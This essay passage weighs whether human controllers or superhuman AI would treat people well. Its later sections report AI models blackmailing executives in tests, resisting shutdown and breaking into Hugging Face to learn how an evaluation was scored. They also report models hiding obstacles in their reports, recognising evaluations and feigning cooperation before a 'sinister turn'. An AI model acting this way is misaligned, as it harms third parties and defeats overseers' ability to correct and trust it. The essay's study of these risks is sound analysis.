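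*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprints the passage. Its author wrote that a ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until ordinary people died out. A soft-hearted elite would act as good shepherds, making sure that everyone had enough to eat, a healthy upbringing and a wholesome hobby, and that anyone dissatisfied received "treatment". People might be happy then, but they would have "the status of domestic animals".

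Kurzweil did not reveal until the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. Even the kindest of the three elites leaves people completely dependent, so it fails the third condition of safety, that people keep a say over their future. But Kaczynski gave no reason to think any of the three more likely than the others, and he did not consider an elite that lets people overrule it.

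Joy ended his essay by hoping for a society founded on altruism, but in practice he proposed that countries give up the most dangerous technologies under treaties verified by inspectors. He also admired the United States for renouncing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States kept to its renunciation, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

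### Who would end up in control

People who gain total power are unlikely to be a random sample of humanity. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson argues that anyone willing to seize power is probably less moral than average. He expects such people to have more of the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. As an illustration, if 5% of people were ruthless and each was ten times as likely as anyone else to seize power, ruthless people would make up about 34% of those who succeeded.

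Davidson adds that whether a person would seize power depends only partly on his ultimate goals, and more on whether he respects the law and other people's freedom. An idealist who is sure he would run the world better than anyone else might therefore seize power too. This kind of selection would remove people with scruples about power more reliably than it would remove kind people, so the ruler could be someone who treats everyone well but never lets them overrule him.

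The argument is weaker if control falls to someone who didn't seize it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he is uncomfortable with how much power AI companies are gaining, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A commercial race favors ambitious people who are willing to take risks, but not necessarily cruel ones.

Davidson also suggests that a ruthless person might behave better once his power was secure. Ruthless people often hurt others to get something, such as money or safety from rivals. Someone who already ruled the world and had almost unlimited wealth would gain less by hurting others.

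The example of Leopold II of Belgium supports both halves of this argument. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch, and parliament extended the vote during his reign. In the Congo Free State, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents forced villagers to collect rubber, and killed or mutilated many who failed to collect enough. The same man ruled both, so the difference lay largely in what others could stop him from doing. But Leopold's agents committed these crimes to get rubber, and a ruler with machines to do the work would have no use for forced labour.

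Other rulers have been cruel even though they already had what they needed. Stalin had defeated every serious rival by the time he began the Great Terror in 1937. He was secure by most measures but didn't feel secure, and better technology might not have reassured him.

Some rulers do give power away. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan pressed democracy on subjects who were mostly content without it, and he abdicated in 2006, before the first parliamentary elections. But his generosity, though sincere, covered only the people he regarded as his own. In the early 1990s, his government had driven out about 100,000 ethnic Nepalis, roughly a sixth of the population.

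### How people behave when nothing compels them

Economists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. In a meta-analysis called *Dictator Games*, Christoph Engel (2011) combined 616 versions of the experiment, with more than 41,000 participants. On average, people gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally and 5% gave all of it.

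The average share given is far above the 1% or less that would keep everyone comfortable after enormous growth. But a single ruler could be much less generous than average, and more than a third of the participants gave nothing. Optimists can reply that the games measure small generosity badly, because a typical participant had about $10 to share, and someone willing to give only 1% of it would usually have been recorded as giving nothing.

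Generosity also depended on the situation. Engel found that people gave less when they had earned the money and more when the recipient seemed deserving. The founders of AI companies will probably feel that they earned their fortunes, and people who no longer work may seem less deserving to them. Whoever controlled superhuman AI could also take from others instead of giving. In an experiment by the economist John List (2007) with nearly 200 participants, some had the option to take money from the stranger as well as give it. Far fewer of these participants gave anything, though not all of them took as much as possible.

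The most encouraging result comes from Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), who had Dutch participants with at least a million euros divide money with strangers. The millionaires gave more to strangers on low incomes than people had in any earlier study, and they were more generous when the stranger had no power than when the stranger could punish a mean offer. The sums were trivial for a millionaire, so the study shows that rich people can be generous when giving costs them little, as it might in a singularity.

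An elite may also have its own idea of what is fair. *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2015) compared 208 students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to powerful jobs, with about 1,000 ordinary Americans. Each participant divided money with a stranger many times. Sometimes a dollar given up became several dollars for the stranger, and sometimes it became much less. Varying the rate made it possible to separate selfishness from a preference for a larger total over a more equal split.

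The students were more selfish than the other Americans. About four-fifths of them also preferred efficiency, meaning a larger total, to equality, compared with roughly half of the wider sample. Rulers with these preferences might share readily whenever sharing made the world richer overall, but see little wrong with a permanent gap between themselves and everyone else. However, the students had no great power yet, and they may differ from the engineers who run AI companies.

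Power itself might also change people. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which leaders of small groups decided everyone's pay. They could choose a split that cost the group more than the leader gained. Among the 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to do this. A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over several rounds. The more honest ones behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

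These findings come from one team and involve small sums of money, and related research has often failed to hold up. In one well-known experiment, people who had just recalled having power were worse at seeing another person's point of view. Many Labs 3 (2016), which repeated ten experiments at about twenty universities, found no sign of this effect. Another series of studies found that poorer people were more generous than richer ones. Stamos and colleagues (2020) failed to reproduce that result in two replications with methods fixed in advance, and Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) found in large national surveys that people of higher social class were, if anything, more likely to give and to volunteer. The history of governments provides more support than psychology experiments do for the idea that power corrupts.

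### What the very rich have given

Experiments on generosity last an hour and use small amounts of money, so the record of billionaires may be a better guide. Some have given away almost all their wealth. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion, much of it in secret, and kept around $2 million for his old age.

He was unusual. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank that favours taxing the rich, reviewed the record of the Giving Pledge's signatories in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. Among living signatories, only Laura and John Arnold had given away at least half of their fortune. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had kept the promise.

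The living signatories have not broken their word, because the pledge lets them leave the money in their wills. Many have given billions and become richer anyway because their shares rose so quickly. That is a fair defence of their characters, though it no longer applies to most of the signatories who have died. The same pattern would be a serious problem in a singularity, when fortunes might grow faster still.

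In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects people who got rich from AI to give faster because they see the technology as both very dangerous and very promising. There is some early evidence for this. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said they had moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it. Their organisation, Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion to causes such as global health since 2014.

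### The new AI fortunes

Soskis's prediction will soon have a much larger test. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier share offering, and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The financier Steven Rattner calculated that when trading closed the next day, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 founders and employees owned shares worth $433 billion. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) adds that the share price fell 8.5% a day later, after which the households again had more. Families who owe more than they own lower the households' total, but the comparison still gives a sense of how quickly a few thousand people became rich.

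Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would have been worth $112 billion at the offering price. Amodei said they were responding to the danger of a "level of wealth concentration that will break society". He also criticised the view, common among rich people in technology, that philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless, calling it "cynical and nihilistic", according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*.

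The founders' pledge of 80% is far more than the Giving Pledge asks for, though they would still keep about $4 billion each on average. In its filing for the share offering, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates or recipients. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, so it would be unfair to blame them for not having donated the money yet.

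Anthropic has made firmer arrangements for some of its own shares. It put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which Canelakes valued at about $74 billion on 23 November, and its board may add more if the company's value rises. It also matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, giving up to three for each one. Together, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were worth about $144 billion. But Anthropic still wholly owns the fund and had not announced when it would start paying out.

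If the $144 billion were divided equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive a single payment of about $18. The founders' pledge would raise this to about $32. If Anthropic's shares became 100 times as valuable, each person would receive roughly $3,200, or about three months of today's average world income per person. Charity from one company could pay for a great deal of medicine or basic research, but supporting people without work would require many more donors or a tax system.

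The founders could also give away the money without giving up control. Together they keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder who gave away 98% of his shares would still help decide how to use those votes. The company argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This is a reasonable argument, since outside investors might well press for faster releases and fewer safety tests, but this arrangement requires the public to trust seven people it did not choose.

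### Promises to share control

OpenAI made the more ambitious promise. It began in 2015 as a charity that aimed to make AI benefit all of humanity. When it needed more money than donors would give, it took on investors but capped their profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. A cap that high would make little difference to an ordinary company, but in a singularity profits could have been so large that this pledge was worth more than all the others combined.

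In October 2025 OpenAI replaced investors' capped profit shares with ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. The change also removed the limit investors had accepted on their returns, years before it could have cost them anything.

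OpenAI's founders may have been sincere. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that they honestly meant to run a charity and then "gradually got better and better reasons" to become a business. Without investors, OpenAI could not have paid for the computing power it needed to keep up with Google. If the commenter is right, the case is more worrying than simple greed, because well-meaning people reached much the same result through a series of reasonable decisions.

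The nonprofit had already failed once to enforce its control over the company. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors objected, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety.

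The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's board with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, in a paper that Gioino (2026) describes in *Harvard Law*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop licensing sales in Israel, but Unilever overruled them the next year by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights. Fried thinks OpenAI's board likewise got the reverse of what it intended, since Altman stayed and the directors most worried about safety lost their seats.

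Both groups of directors had legal authority, but other people had the money or did the work. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated because the company could not function without them. If AI had been doing their jobs, he could not have relied on a staff revolt to bring him back. Nor could staff replaced by AI stop a reckless chief executive in future by threatening to leave.

The Foundation has stronger powers on paper since the restructuring. It appoints and can remove every director of the company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Fried doubts that this will change much, because he thinks Altman chose the company's current board and because almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on it. OpenAI has partly addressed this objection. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano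 joined that board in September 2026. But Altman, or someone he designates, normally still decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and Anthropic describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. One of the trustees is Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US central bank. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", since the founders helped to pick the first trustees.

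Outsiders can't check some of the most important details of the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), notes that the agreement governing it is not public. In October 2026, shortly before the share offering, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. This left the trust's directors without a majority, and the chief executive could break a tied vote. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat. Fried told Gioino in June that a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the trust. He thinks this makes the arrangement more stable, because the trustees have a reason not to push too hard. Someone who wanted the trust to stop a dangerous project might see the same rule as the arrangement's main weakness.

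Both companies have offered a share of control when they had no legal duty to, which is some evidence of good intentions. But neither has shown that its overseers could stop it from doing something its leaders, staff and investors all wanted.

### A promise to stop

The other test of good intentions is whether a company will hold back when doing so is against its interests. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development of any model that became dangerous faster than the company could make it safe. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

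Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one of the danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also says that one company alone may be unable to build some of the strictest protections, such as those against theft by the most capable foreign governments. In place of the commitment, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals that people could judge it by.

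Critics believe that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now regard safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. Williams and Freund are more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that a footnote had long allowed it to relax its protections if competitors did not match them. They prefer an honest statement to a commitment the company would not have kept. But they also think that the new reports leave Anthropic "grading its own homework", and that it let people believe the old promise was binding.

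In April 2025, OpenAI similarly said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

If Anthropic's explanation is sincere, it could drop the promise without its motives getting worse, because it believed that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. Competition can therefore make a kind company act much like an unkind one. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. It has done some of this, including giving $40 million in 2026 to a group that advocates AI safeguards.

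### Giving and refraining

A few generous people can pay for a great deal, but they can't guarantee that others won't abuse their power. Suppose that five people control the most powerful AI, and each independently has an 80% chance of being generous, meaning that they would both share the gains and refrain from abusing their power. The chance that at least one shares is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while the chance that all five refrain from abuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

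Having more controllers would make both a donor and an abuse of power more likely. With 20 controllers, at least one donor would be practically certain, but the chance that nobody abused their power would be only about 1%.

Real controllers would not be independent, because they would face the same competitors, read the same books and hire from the same universities. If they were so alike that either all five were generous or none were, the chance that all were generous and the chance that at least one was would both be 80%. Similarity therefore raises both the chance that none would be generous and the chance that all would be.

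The example also holds only if people who give refrain from abuse, and some don't. Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation, is serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Andrew Carnegie gave away about 90% of his fortune, much of it to build libraries, but in 1892 his steel company broke a strike at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in which several workers died. Carnegie decided how the money was spent, and the steelworkers might have preferred higher wages to libraries.

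One person's abuse would do less harm if the others could stop it. If abuse of power could succeed only when at least three of the five were willing to take part, the chance of it would fall from 67% to about 6%. That improvement comes entirely from the controllers' power over one another, which is a governance safeguard, and not from any of them being kinder. It would disappear if one of them became too powerful for the others to stop.

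The risk of abuse also grows over time. If five successors took over with the same odds, the chance that neither generation included an abuser would be about 11%. Rulers who lived for centuries would avoid this problem, but people would then depend on the character of those few rulers staying the same for that long.

There is good reason to expect some generosity from whoever controls the technology, but very little to expect an altruistic technocracy in which all of them are kind and remain so. Generosity could plausibly feed and house everyone if the donors controlled enough of the wealth and the others in control did not interfere. But it could not secure people's say over their future unless the donors used their power to create limits that neither they nor their successors could remove. They would have to create those limits early, while they still wanted to and before a rival made doing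 so seem too dangerous.

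## Whether superhuman AI would itself treat people well

Generous owners could protect people only if their machines obeyed them. If a superintelligence had its own aims, its owners would be as dependent on those aims as everyone else. Some optimists expect great intelligence to lead to good values. Others think developers can train AI to have them.

### Whether intelligence leads to morality

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces to Immanuel Kant the hope that intelligence makes a mind good. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would lead to a "morality explosion", and people could expect the resulting machines to be benign. David Hume thought instead that reason only works out how to get what one wants, so on his view a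 machine could want anything, however intelligent it was. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer nearer to Kant, because they hope that the ability to reason might lead to moral insight. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines a modern argument for the optimistic answer. It needs three premises:

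1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence could discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an action is right is motivated to do it.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers who study the foundations of ethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between moral judgement and motivation. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, believers in objective moral truth are more likely to reject the link. Many who accept the link think it holds only for psychologically normal or rational people, or that other desires can override the motivation.

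Dung's main objection is that the third premise is about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what an intelligent being will do. An ethics professor might give excellent moral advice but never feel any urge to follow it. Philosophers who accept the premise say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements, but they don't deny that he could exist. A machine might likewise state that killing is wrong and then kill people, and the premise would imply only that its statement wasn't a genuine moral judgement.

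Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also distinguishes finding the right moral view from being motivated to act on it. It considers a very good future more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade or compromise than from everyone finding the right moral view. But trade protects only those who have something to offer.

The optimistic answer also requires that morality favour people. Chalmers notes that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence could think it objectively good for machines to replace humans. Most moral theories condemn killing everyone, so morality seems fairly likely to favour human survival. It is less likely to favour letting people decide their own future, since a machine that knew what was right might see little reason to let people overrule it.

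### What the orthogonality thesis shows

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) presents the best-known modern version of Hume's position. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count grains of sand or make paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a being could be irrational in some deeper sense and still be intelligent. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

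The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves. A machine might have other desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like a person's, only greater. But people can question their goals, and someone brought up to make paperclips could decide that this was a waste of a life. A machine with only the narrow intelligence of a chess program couldn't question its goal, but it wouldn't be a threat either.

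Dung replies that the ability to reconsider a goal doesn't supply a reason to change it. A machine that wanted only paperclips would see that giving up its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. This argument is convincing for a machine with a single goal but less so for one with many, because people often revise an aim when it conflicts with something else they care about. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually respond to many considerations at once, so they may be more like people in this respect.

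Bostrom also allows that a machine might change its goals to win others' trust. For example, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners verify the change. That would help people only while the machine needed them as partners. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases of goal change to argue that some combinations of goal and intelligence can't last in some environments. Such cases don't refute the weaker claim that every combination is possible somewhere.

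The mathematician Olle Häggström suggests in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a machine's goals might drift as it reflects on them until they settle. If orthogonality holds, the machine could end up with almost any goals, whereas only one outcome is possible if moral truth compels every intelligent mind. There might instead be a moderate number of stable outcomes, some good for people and some bad, in which case developers would need to start the machine with goals close enough to a good one.

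*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what they learn depends on what they need, and intelligence cannot realistically be separated completely from values. But this shows only that intelligent beings have some values, which need not include concern for people.

The orthogonality thesis therefore defeats the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it doesn't show that one is likely to be bad. Bostrom accepts that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is easy to build. But in 2012 he thought a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That is less obvious now that developers start by training AI on human writing instead of programming in a single goal.

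### Why a machine might seek power

A machine could harm people without disliking them, while pursuing some other goal. Bostrom argues that a machine would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stayed in operation, kept the goal unchanged, became more intelligent, improved its technology and acquired resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first of these with a machine asked to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

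A machine with a modest goal might still make far-reaching plans. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more and more resources to check its count, unless checking carried some penalty. People might interfere by trying to switch it off, and they also occupy land and use energy that it could use.

A simple calculation shows why the argument applies to so many goals. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves nine others within reach. If the machine ranked the ten at random, its favourite would be among the nine 90% of the time, so it would usually prefer to stay on.

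Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops a more general version of the argument and concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth", but he also shows that it often predicts little. For example, one option might offer more money and another more knowledge, and which of them gives a machine more power to achieve its goals depends on what those goals are. The argument predicts more for a machine with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a singularity could create, because such power would help with nearly any goal.

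However, developers don't choose goals at random, and an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that a machine that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but would be very unlikely to seize the world as a result. To predict a catastrophe, pessimists must show that machines would seek power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

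Thorstad is right that superhuman AI wouldn't automatically lead to catastrophe. But he refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people, and whether machines would care about people is in dispute. Chalmers argues that indifference would be enough to cause disaster. If a superintelligence valued scientific progress but was indifferent to whether humans existed, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

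Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful machine with different values would have little incentive to obey human laws. Its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

### Whether competition would favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition could produce selfish machines even if nobody set out to build them. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems have all three, because they differ from one another, developers base new versions on old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

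Hendrycks compares an AI that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught breaking it. The second has more options, so a company that uses it may beat its rivals. Some developers might build altruistic systems, but less scrupulous systems would outcompete the altruistic ones. Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that today's AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. Developers can select for obedience when they choose which models to copy, as breeders do when they choose which dogs have puppies. Competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines, for example, advertise their safety records because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Strict regulation can help too, as it did in making nuclear power much safer.

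Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people breed some dogs for aggression and armies will want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) argues that such systems are further off than the evolution researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that a threat this serious justifies precautions even before it is certain.

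The comparison with airlines is reassuring only if regulators and courts punish dangerous products and customers can recognise them. Customers would find it hard to recognise the danger in an AI adviser that flatters them. An intelligence explosion would also mean that machines replace humans in selecting the traits of new AI systems. Boudry and Friederich point out that these machines might plan their successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. The successors need not be selfish, but they would have whatever values the earlier machines chose to give them.

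### The cases for extinction and for decent machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, holds the best-known pessimistic position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI thinks such a machine would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be wrong, and that pursuing them would be lethal to humanity.

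In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, explain why they expect a superhuman AI to have the wrong goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing values into it directly, and many different sets of values could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people then invented sweeteners without calories. A machine trained to please people might similarly prefer something that merely resembled pleased people. Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers would get only one chance, because nobody could correct a machine that had already taken control.

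The comparison with evolution shows that training can miss its target, but not how often or how badly. Most people still love their children, which is close to what evolution favoured.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue the opposite in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) and put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 1%. Developers can inspect and adjust every part of a model's network, which gives them far more control than evolution had over human brains. Moral values also appear throughout human writing and are simple enough for children to learn, so Belrose and Pope expect a model to absorb them early, before it can deceive its developers in sophisticated ways. Developers can then reward good conduct directly.

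In a small example, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and relieve suffering, not to cause unnecessary harm.

This is a good answer to the old fear that a machine would take its instructions too literally. But it shows only that the model can predict what a decent person would say, and the model might still act differently. Human writing also contains the thoughts of tyrants and swindlers, and a model trained only to imitate it could act like them too. The optimists' argument therefore depends on training the model to behave well, which is itself a motive-based safeguard. Their argument gives a reason to think such a safeguard could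 work, but it doesn't show that people would be safe without one.

### How AI behaved in 2025 and 2026

In ordinary use, AI behaves well most of the time. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied about 308,000 conversations in which Anthropic's Claude gave advice or opinions. Claude mostly expressed values such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. It strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations, usually when the user wanted something unethical. It rarely expressed dominance or amorality, and probably did so when users had deliberately got around its training. The researchers were studying their own company's product, and a conversation gives an AI few chances to seize power or resources, but the result fits what most users see.

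Models have behaved much worse in some artificial tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies jobs at fictional firms. Some learned that they faced replacement, or that the firm's plans conflicted with their instructions. Models from every developer sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmail. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use. The test shows that models that behave well in conversation can still do harm in other situations, but it doesn't measure how common those situations are.

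Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the behaviour disappeared when they made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The model had probably been trying too hard to finish its work, not trying to survive. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bostrom's argument that an AI would have reason to resist shutdown doesn't require a survival instinct, only a task the AI can't finish once someone has switched it off.

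Training can also have unexpected effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave answers such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans about 20% of the time. The effect vanished when the training examples said that the user wanted flawed code for a class. A model's good and bad traits therefore seem to be linked across areas. This gives optimists a reason to hope that decency learned in one area will spread to others, but it also means that a small mistake in training can do wide damage.

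In the most serious known incident, in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

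The agents had a narrow task, and nobody had given them the goal of gaining power. Access to another company's computers looked useful for the task, much as Bostrom's argument would predict. Thorstad had written the month before that no known case of a model learning the wrong goal came close to what a catastrophe would require. That still seems true, because the agents apparently broke in to get information about a test, not to control people. Break-ins are also more likely in a test of hacking skills than in ordinary office work. But hundreds of capable agents disregarded another company's rights when doing so seemed useful, which weakens the hope that such systems would have scruples like Thorstad's about robbing banks.

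The safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

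Even a superhuman AI with good values could take away people's say over the future. If it protected those values from change, it would stop people from revising them after finding a mistake or changing their minds.

Newer models don't improve in every respect. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that these two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

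### What current models can show about stronger ones

Models have become far more capable since 2023 without becoming generally hostile. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence alone makes a machine malicious, though few serious pessimists believe that. It also shows that developers can train very capable systems to behave well most of the time, although training has not eliminated misconduct.

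An AI that treats people well most of the time may not be safe enough. If a model passed a million independent tests without a serious failure, its developers could be 95% confident that it failed fewer than about three times in a million. At that rate, a system that handled a billion tasks a day could still fail 3,000 times daily. People could probably repair the damage from most failures, as long as none of them put the system beyond human control.

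Tests also show only how a model behaves in similar situations, and no safe test can give a model a real opportunity to take over the world. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated.

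In 2012, Bostrom described the worst version of this problem, in which a machine with bad goals might cooperate for as long as cooperation served those goals. Once it expected to do better without people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Years of good conduct would therefore not distinguish such a machine from one with sincere goodwill.

Current models still provide some evidence about whether AI's good behaviour is real or a pretence. A model too weak to keep up a careful pretence probably behaves well because training has taught it to. Good behaviour will become weaker evidence as models get better at pretending, unless researchers also get better at understanding how models work inside.

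A superintelligence might also be many generations removed from any model that people had tested, and a small chance of losing good values in each generation would add up. Chalmers suggests, for example, that in an emergency a machine might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get its values right. Machines with good values might find and repair such faults, but people could check the repairs only while they still understood the machines' work.

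## Whether people would still have an income when machines do the work

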